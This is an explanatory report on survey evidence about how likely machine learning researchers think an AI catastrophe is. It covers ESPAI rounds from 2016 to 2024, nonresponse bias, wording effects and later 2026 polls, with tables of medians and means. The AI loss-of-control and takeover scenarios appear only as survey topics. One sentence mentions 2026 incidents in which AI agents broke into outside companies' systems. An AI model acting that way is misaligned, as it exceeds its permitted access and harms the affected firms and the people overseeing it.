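# What surveys show about the AI catastrophe beliefs of machine learning researchers who stay quiet

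## The question and how researchers are surveyed

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which researchers build programs that learn from data. Some of these researchers argue publicly about whether more advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Many others publish technical work but stay out of that debate. A journalist or legislator who wants to know what "AI researchers" think about the danger is mostly asking about this second group, whose members have said little about it publicly.

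Below, a *quiet researcher* is someone who publishes machine learning research and has taken no public position on catastrophic AI risk. Signing an open letter about extinction counts as taking a position, as does giving a view on the risk in an interview or blog post. Publishing a paper on bias in hiring software or answering a questionnaire anonymously does not. The definition doesn't depend on what the person believes.

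Researchers who stay quiet might think the probability of AI catastrophe is zero, or too close to zero to be worth more thought. They might privately give it a non-negligible probability. Or they might have no settled view, because they have never considered the question or have considered it without reaching an answer. Any large field will contain all three groups, so the useful question is what share of researchers is in each. The threshold for "non-negligible" is a convention. The main survey treats 5 percent as nontrivial, but someone could defend a much lower threshold because the catastrophe could kill everyone alive.

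People already make conflicting claims about what these researchers believe. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, wrote in its *FAQ* that people have often assumed or said that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, cited the median answer from AI Impacts' surveys to show how researchers see the danger. In the same article, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown.

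### Why published arguments cannot settle it

People who speak publicly about AI catastrophe chose to speak or were chosen by a reporter, so their views may differ from those of researchers who stay quiet. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, and that his colleague Evan Hubinger, whose job is to align AI systems with human values, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes two doubters. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims need to be falsifiable, and Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks an AI system would probably fail at assembling a lethal virus.

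Collecting more testimony does not make the sample representative. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released 12 by the time SMARTmania published its Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade acknowledges that its sample is unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

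Readers can't infer from a field's publications how many of its members take the risk of AI catastrophe seriously unless they know how often people with each view write about it. Suppose a field has 10,000 members, of whom 1,000 take the risk seriously, 1,000 dismiss it and 8,000 have no view. If one in twenty of those with a view writes about it, readers find 50 worried authors and 50 dismissive ones. Now suppose that 5,000 members take the risk seriously but only one in a hundred of them writes about it, perhaps because they fear for their reputations, while 500 dismiss it and one in ten of those writes. Readers again find 50 of each, although five times as many members are concerned.

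The remedy is to ask people who did not volunteer an opinion. Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They explained that some circles were concerned about superintelligent machines while others ignored the issue or considered it science fiction, and they wanted to learn the actual distribution of opinion. Other teams have surveyed AI experts since at least 2009. AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, which is the main evidence here.

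### How the Expert Survey on Progress in AI works

AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024 (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). The questions have stayed almost identical, apart from additions and small updates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the method, describing the 2023 round from the first list of names to the final data cleaning. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on AI risk, paid for that round.

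Through 2022, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the most prestigious machine learning conferences. The 2022 invitations went to a random half of the previous year's authors. From 2023 it also invited people who had published in the journal JMLR or at the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, the last two of which cover a wider range of AI topics. The only requirement is a recent paper at one of these venues, so a specialist in theorem proving who has never thought about extinction is invited on the same terms as a safety researcher. The list includes students who co-authored a single paper, but it omits people who publish only elsewhere and industry staff whose employers keep their work private.

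For the 2023 survey, the team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. Each person received an advance notice and then a private link, and some received several reminders over the following days. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and deliberately did not mention risk, because researchers who knew that the questions covered extinction might accept or decline for that reason. The team also told recipients that it would anonymise the results.

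For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts ran a small experiment on payment. The team put the addresses in random order, offered the first 1,003 people $50 to take part, and offered the next 1,003 nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. Recipients could take the money as a gift card or a prepaid card, or give it to a charity.

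AI Impacts assigns many of its survey questions to respondents at random, partly to keep the survey short. In 2023, for example, each respondent estimated when AI could do four tasks from a list of 39. A question may therefore have only a few hundred answers because only a random subset of respondents saw it, not because most people skipped it.

The survey first asks every respondent to assume that *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) will exist at some point. AI Impacts defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondent then divides 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, the survey asks each respondent one of three more direct questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly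 permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 about half of the respondents gave the probability that "future AI advances" would cause this, and about a quarter gave the probability that it would come from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The remaining quarter answered the "future AI advances" question with a time limit of "within the next 100 years".

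Random assignment also makes the wordings comparable. The groups who see each version should hold similar beliefs on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference has to come from the question. This is called a *wording effect*. The team tried out questions beforehand by having test respondents think aloud as they answered. But randomisation only starts after someone has opened the survey, so it makes each subgroup representative of the people who answered and can't make those people representative of everyone invited.

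### Reading a set of answers

Reports of these surveys summarize hundreds or thousands of answers with a few figures, mainly the median, the mean and the share of answers above some threshold. For example, nine hypothetical researchers might give these probabilities of catastrophe, in percent: 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 60.

The median, the middle answer when all nine are put in order, is 5 percent. The mean, the sum of the answers divided by nine, is 12 percent. Four of the nine answers, or 44 percent, are at least 10 percent. The table shows how two changes affect these figures.

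| Invented answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 5% | 12% | 44% |
| The highest answer rises from 60 to 100 | 5% | 16.4% | 44% |
| The two people who gave 0 never reply | 10% | 15.4% | 57% |

One very alarmed person can move the mean a lot without changing the median, so the median is the safer guide to a group in which a few members give very high numbers. But it still depends on who replies. When the two dismissive researchers don't respond, the median doubles, even though nobody has changed their mind.

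The threshold share also has a weakness. People like round numbers, so the share can depend heavily on whether it includes answers exactly at the threshold. Two of the nine gave exactly 10 percent, so 22 percent gave *more than* 10 percent and 44 percent gave *at least* 10 percent. Grace and colleagues' 2024 paper uses both phrases for the same figures, and its graph of them counts answers of 10 percent or higher.

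A median of 5 percent can arise even when few researchers give that answer and a large minority dismiss the risk. In the example, only one person answered 5 percent, while four answered 2 percent or less, including two who answered zero. The full distribution therefore matters for the three possibilities above.

### From survey answers to quiet researchers

Reviewing their results in the version that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, conclude that concern about existential risk is not confined to a few experts but is "widely held within the AI research community". To get from the answers of survey respondents to the beliefs of quiet researchers, someone has to accept four premises:

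1. Most respondents are publicly quiet.
2. Those who answer resemble those who do not.
3. The number a respondent enters expresses a view.
4. The question names the catastrophe at issue.

If all four hold and the probabilities researchers give are non-negligible, then quiet researchers as a group give catastrophe a non-negligible probability. The section "The probabilities researchers have given since 2016" covers those numbers.

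The first premise is plausible given how many people the survey reaches, but it is not true of every respondent. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known public voices on extinction risk, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the risk at 10 percent or more in the Palisade interviews, are among the 2023 participants who agreed to have their names printed. AI Impacts publishes the answers without names, so outsiders cannot remove such people and recalculate the median. A fair number of them would not change it much. If one respondent in ten were a public campaigner, and all of these gave the highest numbers in the survey, the median of the others would be the answer at the 45th percentile of the full set. The section "What researchers say in public compared with what they report privately" discusses this premise.

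The second premise matters more because most invited researchers do not reply. If worried researchers are more likely to answer than unworried ones, the results will overstate concern in the field, an error known as *nonresponse bias*. The bias could also understate concern. It is tested in "Who does not answer and how much that could change the results", which also covers how large it would have to be to overturn the main finding.

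The third premise distinguishes having a private judgment from having no settled view. A *stated probability* is the number that someone types into the box. A person who has never thought about the subject can still type 5, and survey researchers call an answer made up on the spot a *non-attitude*. If many answers are non-attitudes, a median above zero reflects how people fill in forms more than what they believe. "Giving a probability compared with being worried" covers whether the numbers go together with concern, and "How much respondents know about the arguments" covers how much thought lies behind them.

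The fourth premise is about what respondents had in mind. The question about HLMI mentions extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, and the three direct questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so a single number may cover quite different futures. The HLMI question is also conditional on HLMI existing. Someone who gives HLMI a 50 percent chance of ever existing, and a 10 percent chance of ending extremely badly if it does, would answer 10 percent, although the chance of catastrophe by that route is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percent. "How question wording changes the answers" tests how much such differences change the results.

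## The probabilities researchers have given since 2016

In every round of ESPAI since 2016, the median respondent has given an outcome as bad as human extinction a probability of 5 or 10 percent. In the most recent answers, from December 2024, the median on the broadest of the survey's direct questions was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023.

The table shows the ESPAI results alongside those of Müller and Bostrom and of a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, who describe it in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). "Extremely bad" is the worst of the five outcomes in the HLMI question, and "extinction or similar" means the extinction or disempowerment described in the three direct questions.

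| Survey | Respondents | Question | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | "Extremely bad" impact of HLMI (their definition) | – | 18% | – |
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | – | – |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 296 | Similar to ESPAI's "extremely bad" | 2% | – | – |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | – | 48% |
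| ESPAI 2022 | part of the 738 | "Future AI advances" causing extinction or similar | 5% | – | – |
| ESPAI 2022 | part of the 738 | "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction or similar | 10% | – | – |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | – | 38% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 1,321 | "Future AI advances" causing extinction or similar | 5% | 16.2% | – |
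| ESPAI 2023 | about 660 | "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction or similar | 10% | – | 51% |
| ESPAI 2023 | about 660 | "Future AI advances" causing extinction or similar "within the next 100 years" | 5% | – | – |
| ESPAI 2024 | part of the 1,580 | "Future AI advances" causing extinction or similar | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| ESPAI 2024 | 1,489 | All three direct questions pooled | at least 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

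### Results before 2022

Müller and Bostrom asked about a less capable machine than AI Impacts does. They defined high-level machine intelligence as able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. On average, the 170 respondents gave a 13 percent probability to an impact that was "on balance bad" and 18 percent to an "extremely bad" one, which the questionnaire equated with existential catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom summarised this as about a one in three chance that the development would turn out badly.

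The groups they polled gave different answers. Some respondents had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with a human breadth of ability. Others belonged to the Greek association for AI or appeared on a list of the 100 most cited authors in the field. The most cited authors gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 8 percent, less than half the overall average. They are probably the better guide to ordinary machine learning researchers, because people who travel to a conference about human-level machines are already interested in the subject. However, only 29 of the most cited authors replied, too few to support a firm number.

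For the first ESPAI round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median probability for each of the five outcomes: 20 percent for extremely good, 25 percent for on balance good, 20 percent for neutral, 10 percent for on balance bad and 5 percent for extremely bad. These add up to 80 percent rather than 100 because each median was taken separately. The 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome came from a group that put much more weight on good outcomes than on bad ones.

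Zhang's team surveyed researchers who had presented at ICML or NeurIPS, the two conferences AI Impacts had used in 2016. The respondents' median of 2 percent is the lowest in the table. AI Impacts cited it in its summary of the 2022 round, cautioning that the question was similar but not identical. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues describe them as optimistic about what AI will do for humanity. The newly contacted researchers gave a 50 percent probability of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, which was not significantly different from the 2016 result.

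The median probability was 5 percent in 2016, 2 percent in 2019 and 5 percent in 2022, which is only weak evidence that researchers' estimates fell and then rose again. Most people enter round numbers such as 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10, so the median usually jumps between those values. A small change in the number of sceptical respondents can therefore move it from 5 to 2 or back.

### The 2022 and 2023 rounds

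When AI Impacts repeated its "extremely bad" question in 2022, the median was again 5 percent. The team also added two direct questions that year, and the one about losing control of AI systems had a median of 10 percent. Oddly, the median was higher for this single cause than for all causes together, which has to do with how people respond to wording.

In 2023 the team widened the survey from two publication venues to six and received nearly four times as many responses. The median answer to every question from 2022 stayed the same. A new version with a 100-year limit had a median answer of 5 percent.

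Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022, and hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called extinction risk from AI a global priority. Respondents also expected HLMI much sooner. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, reports that the year in which the combined forecasts reach a 50 percent chance of HLMI went from 2059 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round. If researchers were only repeating the mood of the news, their probability of catastrophe should have risen too, at least a little. The medians did not rise, although a median that moves in steps could miss a small increase.

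### The 2024 round

AI Impacts collected its newest answers in December 2024. In its FAQ of 31 October 2025, it still described the results as "coming soon". The report's title was on its home page by early August 2026, and both Portfolio and SMARTmania date the publication to September 2026. The answers are therefore nearly two years old and predate the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems.

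According to Portfolio, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the six venues used in the previous round. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

On the general question about future AI advances, the median was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. Portfolio also reports pooled results for the three direct questions, which 1,489 people answered. The mean answer was 18.2 percent, 51 percent of people gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. SMARTmania reports the same number of answers, with a mean of 18 percent and a median of 10 percent.

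Portfolio's account covers the direct questions but gives no 2024 figure for the "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI, the only one of these questions that dates from 2016. The 5 percent median from 2016 and the 10 percent median from 2024 come from different questions, so they don't show a rise. Medians can be compared across years for the general question, which AI Impacts first asked in 2022. The median was 5 percent in 2022 and 2023 and 10 percent in 2024.

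### How far apart the answers are

A median gives little information about how many researchers dismiss the risk, and the best figure on that comes from 2022. In AI Impacts' summary of that round, 25 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at exactly zero, and 48 percent put it at 10 percent or more. The median was 5 percent, but only 27 percent of respondents gave an answer above zero and below 10 percent.

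Respondents who typed 0 come closest in the data to clearly dismissing the risk, but Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that she would not be surprised if many of the 0 and 1 percent entries stood for tiny fractions of a percent. Such rounding hardly affects the mean and does not affect the median. It matters a little more for the question of who dismisses the risk, because thinking the chance is one in a million is different from thinking it is impossible, though both answers would fall below any threshold that people commonly use for taking the risk seriously.

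In 2023, about 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and 38 percent gave it at least 10 percent. About two in five therefore put the chance below 5 percent. A reporter who says that AI researchers as a body fear extinction leaves out this large minority.

Many researchers who were optimistic about AI still gave disaster a substantial probability. Grace and colleagues report that 68 percent of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, and that 48 percent of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. About a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48) were therefore optimistic on balance but saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. A slightly larger group, about 35 percent of all respondents, was optimistic and put that chance below 5 percent. Among the pessimists,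 59 percent gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

In the 2024 figures, 51 percent of the pooled answers were 10 percent or higher, so the median is at least 10 percent. The upper quartile (the value that a quarter of answers reach or exceed) is at least 25 percent, because 26 percent of answers were 25 percent or higher.

The average answer among the top 26 percent of respondents can be estimated from the overall mean of 18.2 percent. The estimate assumes that the 49 percent of respondents who answered below 10 percent averaged 2.5 percent, and that the 25 percent who answered from 10 up to 25 percent averaged 14 percent. The true averages cannot be very far from these. Together the two groups contribute 0.49 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 14, or about 4.7 points, to the mean. The top group must contribute the remaining 13.5 points, so its average must be about 52 percent. If the lower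 groups averaged 4 and 17 percent instead, the top group's average would still be about 46 percent.

Roughly a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave probabilities of catastrophe that averaged about 50 percent, and they account for about three quarters of the mean. This is why the mean has been so much higher than the median. The mean of 18 percent is a fair summary of the total concern in the sample, but hardly any respondents gave an answer close to it. Reporting that "the average AI researcher sees an 18 percent chance" will give readers the impression of a consensus that does not exist.

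Graphs can also hide the spread. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) plots the 1,321 answers to the 2023 general question on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 0.1 to 1 percent is the same as from 10 to 100 percent. This separates the small answers, which an ordinary scale crowds together at the left edge. But a logarithmic scale has no position for zero, so readers of any such graph should check how it handles respondents who answered zero.

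### Whether opinion moved between 2023 and 2024

The median doubled from 5 to 10 percent, the most striking change in the series. Researchers may have become more worried, or the survey may have reached a different mix of people.

AI Impacts expanded its survey from NeurIPS and ICML to six venues in 2023, and the median for the general question stayed at 5 percent. The 2024 round used the same six venues, so the wider choice of venues cannot be the explanation. The stable median in 2023 suggests that authors at the added venues did not hold very different views from those at NeurIPS and ICML, though a change of opinion that year could have cancelled out a difference.

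The mean for the general question rose by about an eighth, from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The median doubled because many people answer 5 or 10 and almost nobody answers 7, so it jumps from 5 to 10 once slightly more than half of respondents answer 10 or above. According to AI Impacts, the 45th percentile and the median of the 2023 pooled answers to the direct questions were both 5 percent, so a large block of identical answers was in the middle of the distribution.

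The published shares limit how many respondents it took to double the median. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, depending on which of four questions they were asked. The pooled share for the three direct questions must lie within that range, and it cannot be above 50 percent because the pooled median was 5. In 2024 the pooled share was 51 percent, so it rose by between 1 and 13 percentage points. If it rose from 45 to 51, for example, a difference of six respondents in a hundred would account for a headline that researchers' fear has doubled.

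Chance also affects these figures. With 1,489 answers, a share of 51 percent has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the true share among people like those who responded could be slightly under half, which would put the median below 10 again. The means are less sensitive to this. If the answers in both years had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 24 points, and half of the 2024 respondents saw the general question, as in 2023, then random sampling would ordinarily produce a gap of about 1.1 points between the two means. The actual gap is 2.1 points, nearly twice that, so it is probably more than noise, but not by a wide margin.

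Other answers moved in the same direction, which makes a real shift more plausible. Portfolio reports that the 50 percent date for HLMI moved earlier again, from 2047 to 2042, and that the share of respondents who would be most optimistic with "much slower" global AI development over the next five years rose from 5 to 9 percent. People who expect powerful AI sooner also expect less time to solve its safety problems, so they might be expected to give catastrophe a higher probability. But between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved about twelve years earlier while the median probabilities of catastrophe did not change.

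Even a real shift in respondents' answers can happen without any researcher changing their mind. AI Impacts invites a new set of recent authors each time, so the 2023 authors were not the people invited for the previous round. Young researchers who entered the field after ChatGPT may hold different views from those already in it. The response rate fell from 15 to 10 percent, and the team discarded 472 of the 2,052 replies (23 percent) because it had contacted those people by mistake. These differences in who was counted could easily change the share of respondents above a threshold by six percentage points. According to Portfolio, the survey team also thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies have published less and less at the six venues in recent years. Nobody knows whether this raises or lowers the median.

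A survey team can separate the two explanations by asking the same people again. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey in which Zhang and colleagues recontacted respondents from the 2016 ESPAI. As far as they know, nobody had done this before for forecasts of AI progress. A similar follow-up of the 2023 respondents would show whether individual researchers have raised their estimates. The doubling appears mostly in the median. Until someone runs that follow-up, the most defensible reading is that concern among respondents rose modestly between 2023 and 2024, for uncertain reasons.

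### Weaker checks from 2026

Two later surveys offer a partial check on the ESPAI figures, and neither is as good a guide to the field.

Cybernews, an online cybersecurity publication, polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of them gave at least a 10 percent probability to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. That is close to the ESPAI results, which range from 38 to 51 percent depending on the year and the question. With so few respondents, the margin of error is nearly 10 points either way, so the poll is too small to show whether the field has become somewhat more or less worried since December 2024.

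The people polled also differ from ESPAI's respondents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes them as researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including preprints, which authors can post without peer review. ESPAI requires a paper at one of six selective venues. The poll also came at an unusual time, weeks after Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with his warning about extinction, when the news was full of the subject.

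Playtech found that 9.7 percent of respondents expected AI's overall long-term effect on humanity to be extremely negative, while 48.5 percent expected it to be very or fairly good. The 9.7 percent is the share of respondents, about ten out of 103, who think the worst outcome will happen, though readers could also easily mistake it for an estimate of that outcome's probability. A researcher who gives extinction a 20 percent chance could still expect AI to be good on the whole and would not be among those ten.

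The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of the institute's standing panel, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel included AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. They gave estimates for a world in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and for one in which progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

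| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' estimates for the period to 2100 are similar to those in ESPAI, but the question was different. The definition includes a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves a functioning civilisation, which most ESPAI respondents would presumably not have counted. It omits a future in which humans survive but permanently lose control over their affairs, which ESPAI includes. Both estimates are also conditional on the speed of progress. A forecaster who considered slow and rapid progress equally likely, and who gave 2 and 10 percent for the two cases, would have an overall probability of 6 percent (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10). One who thought rapid progress unlikely would be much closer to 2 percent.

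Recruitment is the greater problem for studying quiet researchers. The institute selects experts for their knowledge of AI and its consequences, and those who join the standing panel agree to forecast AI's effects repeatedly. An author with one paper at AAAI who has never thought about those effects has almost no chance of joining. The panel is useful for measuring what informed people conclude after working through defined scenarios, but it cannot show how common that conclusion is among people who have not done so.

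*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an extreme example of a self-selected group, the audience at a Harvard University event. The organisers adapted the general ESPAI question, and the answers given before the event had a mean of 50.5 percent and a median in the 40 to 60 percent range. The comparable 2023 figures for AI researchers are a mean of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent. The audience also differed from the researchers in ways other than choosing to attend, and the adapted question had an added qualification and preset answer ranges. Even so, the size of the gap indicates how survey results look when interest in the risk decides who takes part. A quarter of ESPAI respondents gave answers at the audience's level, and a great many gave answers near zero.

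*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the general ESPAI question. The researchers caution that the answers are not independent judgments and probably echo the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts. A chatbot's answer of 10 percent may just repeat a survey result, so it adds nothing to what the surveyed researchers said.

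## How question wording changes the answers

A median of 5 or 10 percent is informative about catastrophe only if respondents had a catastrophe in mind when they answered. The median should also stay roughly the same under other reasonable wordings of the question. AI Impacts can check part of this because it randomly assigns respondents different wordings.

### The four ESPAI wordings

ESPAI respondents estimate the probability of disaster twice. They first estimate the chance that the outcome of HLMI will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and later answer one of three direct questions about extinction or similar disempowerment. In the general version, the cause is "future AI advances", and in the loss-of-control version it is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version adds a time limit to the general one.

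The table compares the 2023 answers, which Grace and colleagues break down by question.

| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad", assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The medians hardly differ between question wordings, but the means differ much more. The largest gap is between the question about an "extremely bad" outcome, which has a mean of 9 percent, and the three direct questions, which together have a mean of about 16.6 percent. Different samples can't explain this gap, because nearly everyone answered the "extremely bad" question and then, some minutes later, one of the direct ones.

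Taken literally, the "extremely bad" question should get higher estimates than the direct questions, because it tells respondents to assume that HLMI arrives and describes the outcome more loosely. A respondent could give higher estimates to the direct questions without contradiction by expecting catastrophe from systems weaker than HLMI, for instance because a small group uses them to engineer a virus. But the answer format probably explains more of the pattern. When people divide 100 percent among five outcomes, every point for disaster has to come from another outcome. An optimist who has put 80 percent on good and neutral outcomes has 20 left to share between "on balance bad" and "extremely bad". A direct question asks for a single probability, so respondents can raise it without lowering another answer.

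Answers to the two kinds of question also changed differently over time. In 2022 their means were close, at 14 percent for "extremely bad" and 15.7 percent for the general question. A year later the first had fallen to 9 percent and the second was at 16.2 percent. Judging by the first question, but not the second, researchers were becoming less afraid.

Grace and colleagues think the answers to all four questions are close enough to suggest that most of the probability respondents gave to "extremely bad" outcomes was for extinction or something similar. The medians are too coarse to support that, and the gap between the means is some evidence against it.

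### Why the narrower event had the higher median

Anyone who gave both medians, 10 percent for loss of control and 5 percent for AI advances in general, would be contradicting themselves, because losing control of AI systems is one way AI advances could end in catastrophe. Another is a war fought with AI-designed weapons. Someone who gives loss of control 10 percent must give AI advances at least 10 percent, and about 13 percent if they give all other routes together 3 percent.

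But different random groups answered the two questions, so no respondent could notice the conflict. Everyone's beliefs may be consistent, and the medians can still come out in the wrong order if the wording of one question leads people to give higher numbers than the wording of the other.

Chance alone is a poor explanation for the two groups' answers coming out in the wrong order. The mean for loss of control was 3.2 points higher than the general mean, while random sampling would ordinarily produce a gap of about 1.2 points between groups of this size and spread. The much smaller 2022 groups differed in the same direction, with means of 20.5 percent for loss of control and 15.7 percent for the general question. The effect is real, but the doubled median exaggerates it. In 2023, 51 percent of the loss-of-control group and 47 percent of the general group gave a probability of at least 10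 percent, a difference just large enough to move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

There are several possible reasons for the higher answers. People often judge a specific story more probable than the broader statement that contains it, because the story is easier to imagine, and "human inability to control" AI systems suggests such a story. Some respondents may have read the question as asking how likely extinction or disempowerment would be *if* humans could not control these systems, and that probability would naturally be higher. The wording may also have changed which outcome they pictured. Humans who cannot control their most powerful machines are already partly disempowered, so the cause named in this version nearly implies the result, whereas "future AI advances" does not.

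The 100-year version describes a narrower event than the general question, and as expected, its answers were lower, with 41 percent of respondents giving a probability of at least 10 percent, compared with 47 percent for the general question. At face value, the means imply that respondents placed about nine tenths of the risk (14.4 out of 16.2 points) within the next century, but many of them may have paid little attention to the time limit.

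These results weaken an argument in the AI Impacts FAQ. Grace reasons there that if some respondents put the risk at 5 percent or more within 100 years, and others put it at 5 percent or more from a specific cause, then the group as a whole must think the risk from all causes, over all time, is at least 5 percent. This is correct for consistent people, since a broad event is at least as probable as any narrower one inside it. But the same reasoning applied to the loss-of-control answers gives a general risk of at least 10 percent, and the group asked the general question in 2023 had a median of 5 percent. Grace's conclusion is still true of the survey, but only because every version of the question had a median of at least 5 percent.

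The breakdown by wording also allows a closer estimate of the change between 2023 and 2024. Across the three direct questions, weighted by number of answers, about 47 percent of respondents in 2023 answered 10 percent or more. The share in 2024 was 51 percent, a rise of 4 or 5 percentage points if respondents received the three versions in similar proportions in both years.

### How much of the number is extinction

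Media reports often shorten the result to a chance of extinction, though none of the four questions was about extinction alone. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the early January 2024 headlines about the 2023 results were all variations on a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace lists the breadth of the survey's direct questions among its real limitations. The team deliberately made them broader than extinction to include futures that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive. As a result, nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5 percent is for literal extinction. Grace thinks there is some evidence that the share is low, since some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments and, in her experience, AI researchers commonly express more concern about issues other than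 extinction. She adds that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind.

A question about extinction alone gets lower estimates, although from different people. Grace and colleagues summarise a 2022 forecasting tournament described by Karger and colleagues in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The organisers asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. The tournament had only 59 specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risk combined, so the 3 percent has a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from about 0.5 to 10 percent. The AI experts also had a time limit and an unusual amount of time for reflection, so the difference from ESPAI is not purely due to the definition.

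Answers to questions without numbers are even harder to compare. In a 2022 survey, Michael and colleagues asked people who publish at computational linguistics conferences whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of 327 participants, 36 percent agreed and 64 percent disagreed. Because "plausible" has no fixed threshold, a person who puts the chance at 5 percent could honestly answer either way, so those who disagreed did not necessarily dismiss the risk.

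### The same survey, decades apart

Wording matters much more in ESPAI's questions about timing. AI Impacts asks some respondents when HLMI, which it defines by *tasks*, will be feasible. It asks others about full automation of labor, when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so once HLMI is feasible, full automation should be too, or nearly so. The table shows the year in which the combined forecasts reach a 50 percent chance. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio. The HLMI date from the 2022 survey is one year later than the one AI Impacts first published, because of small changes to the analysis.

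| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Answers to the two questions moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 28 years later.

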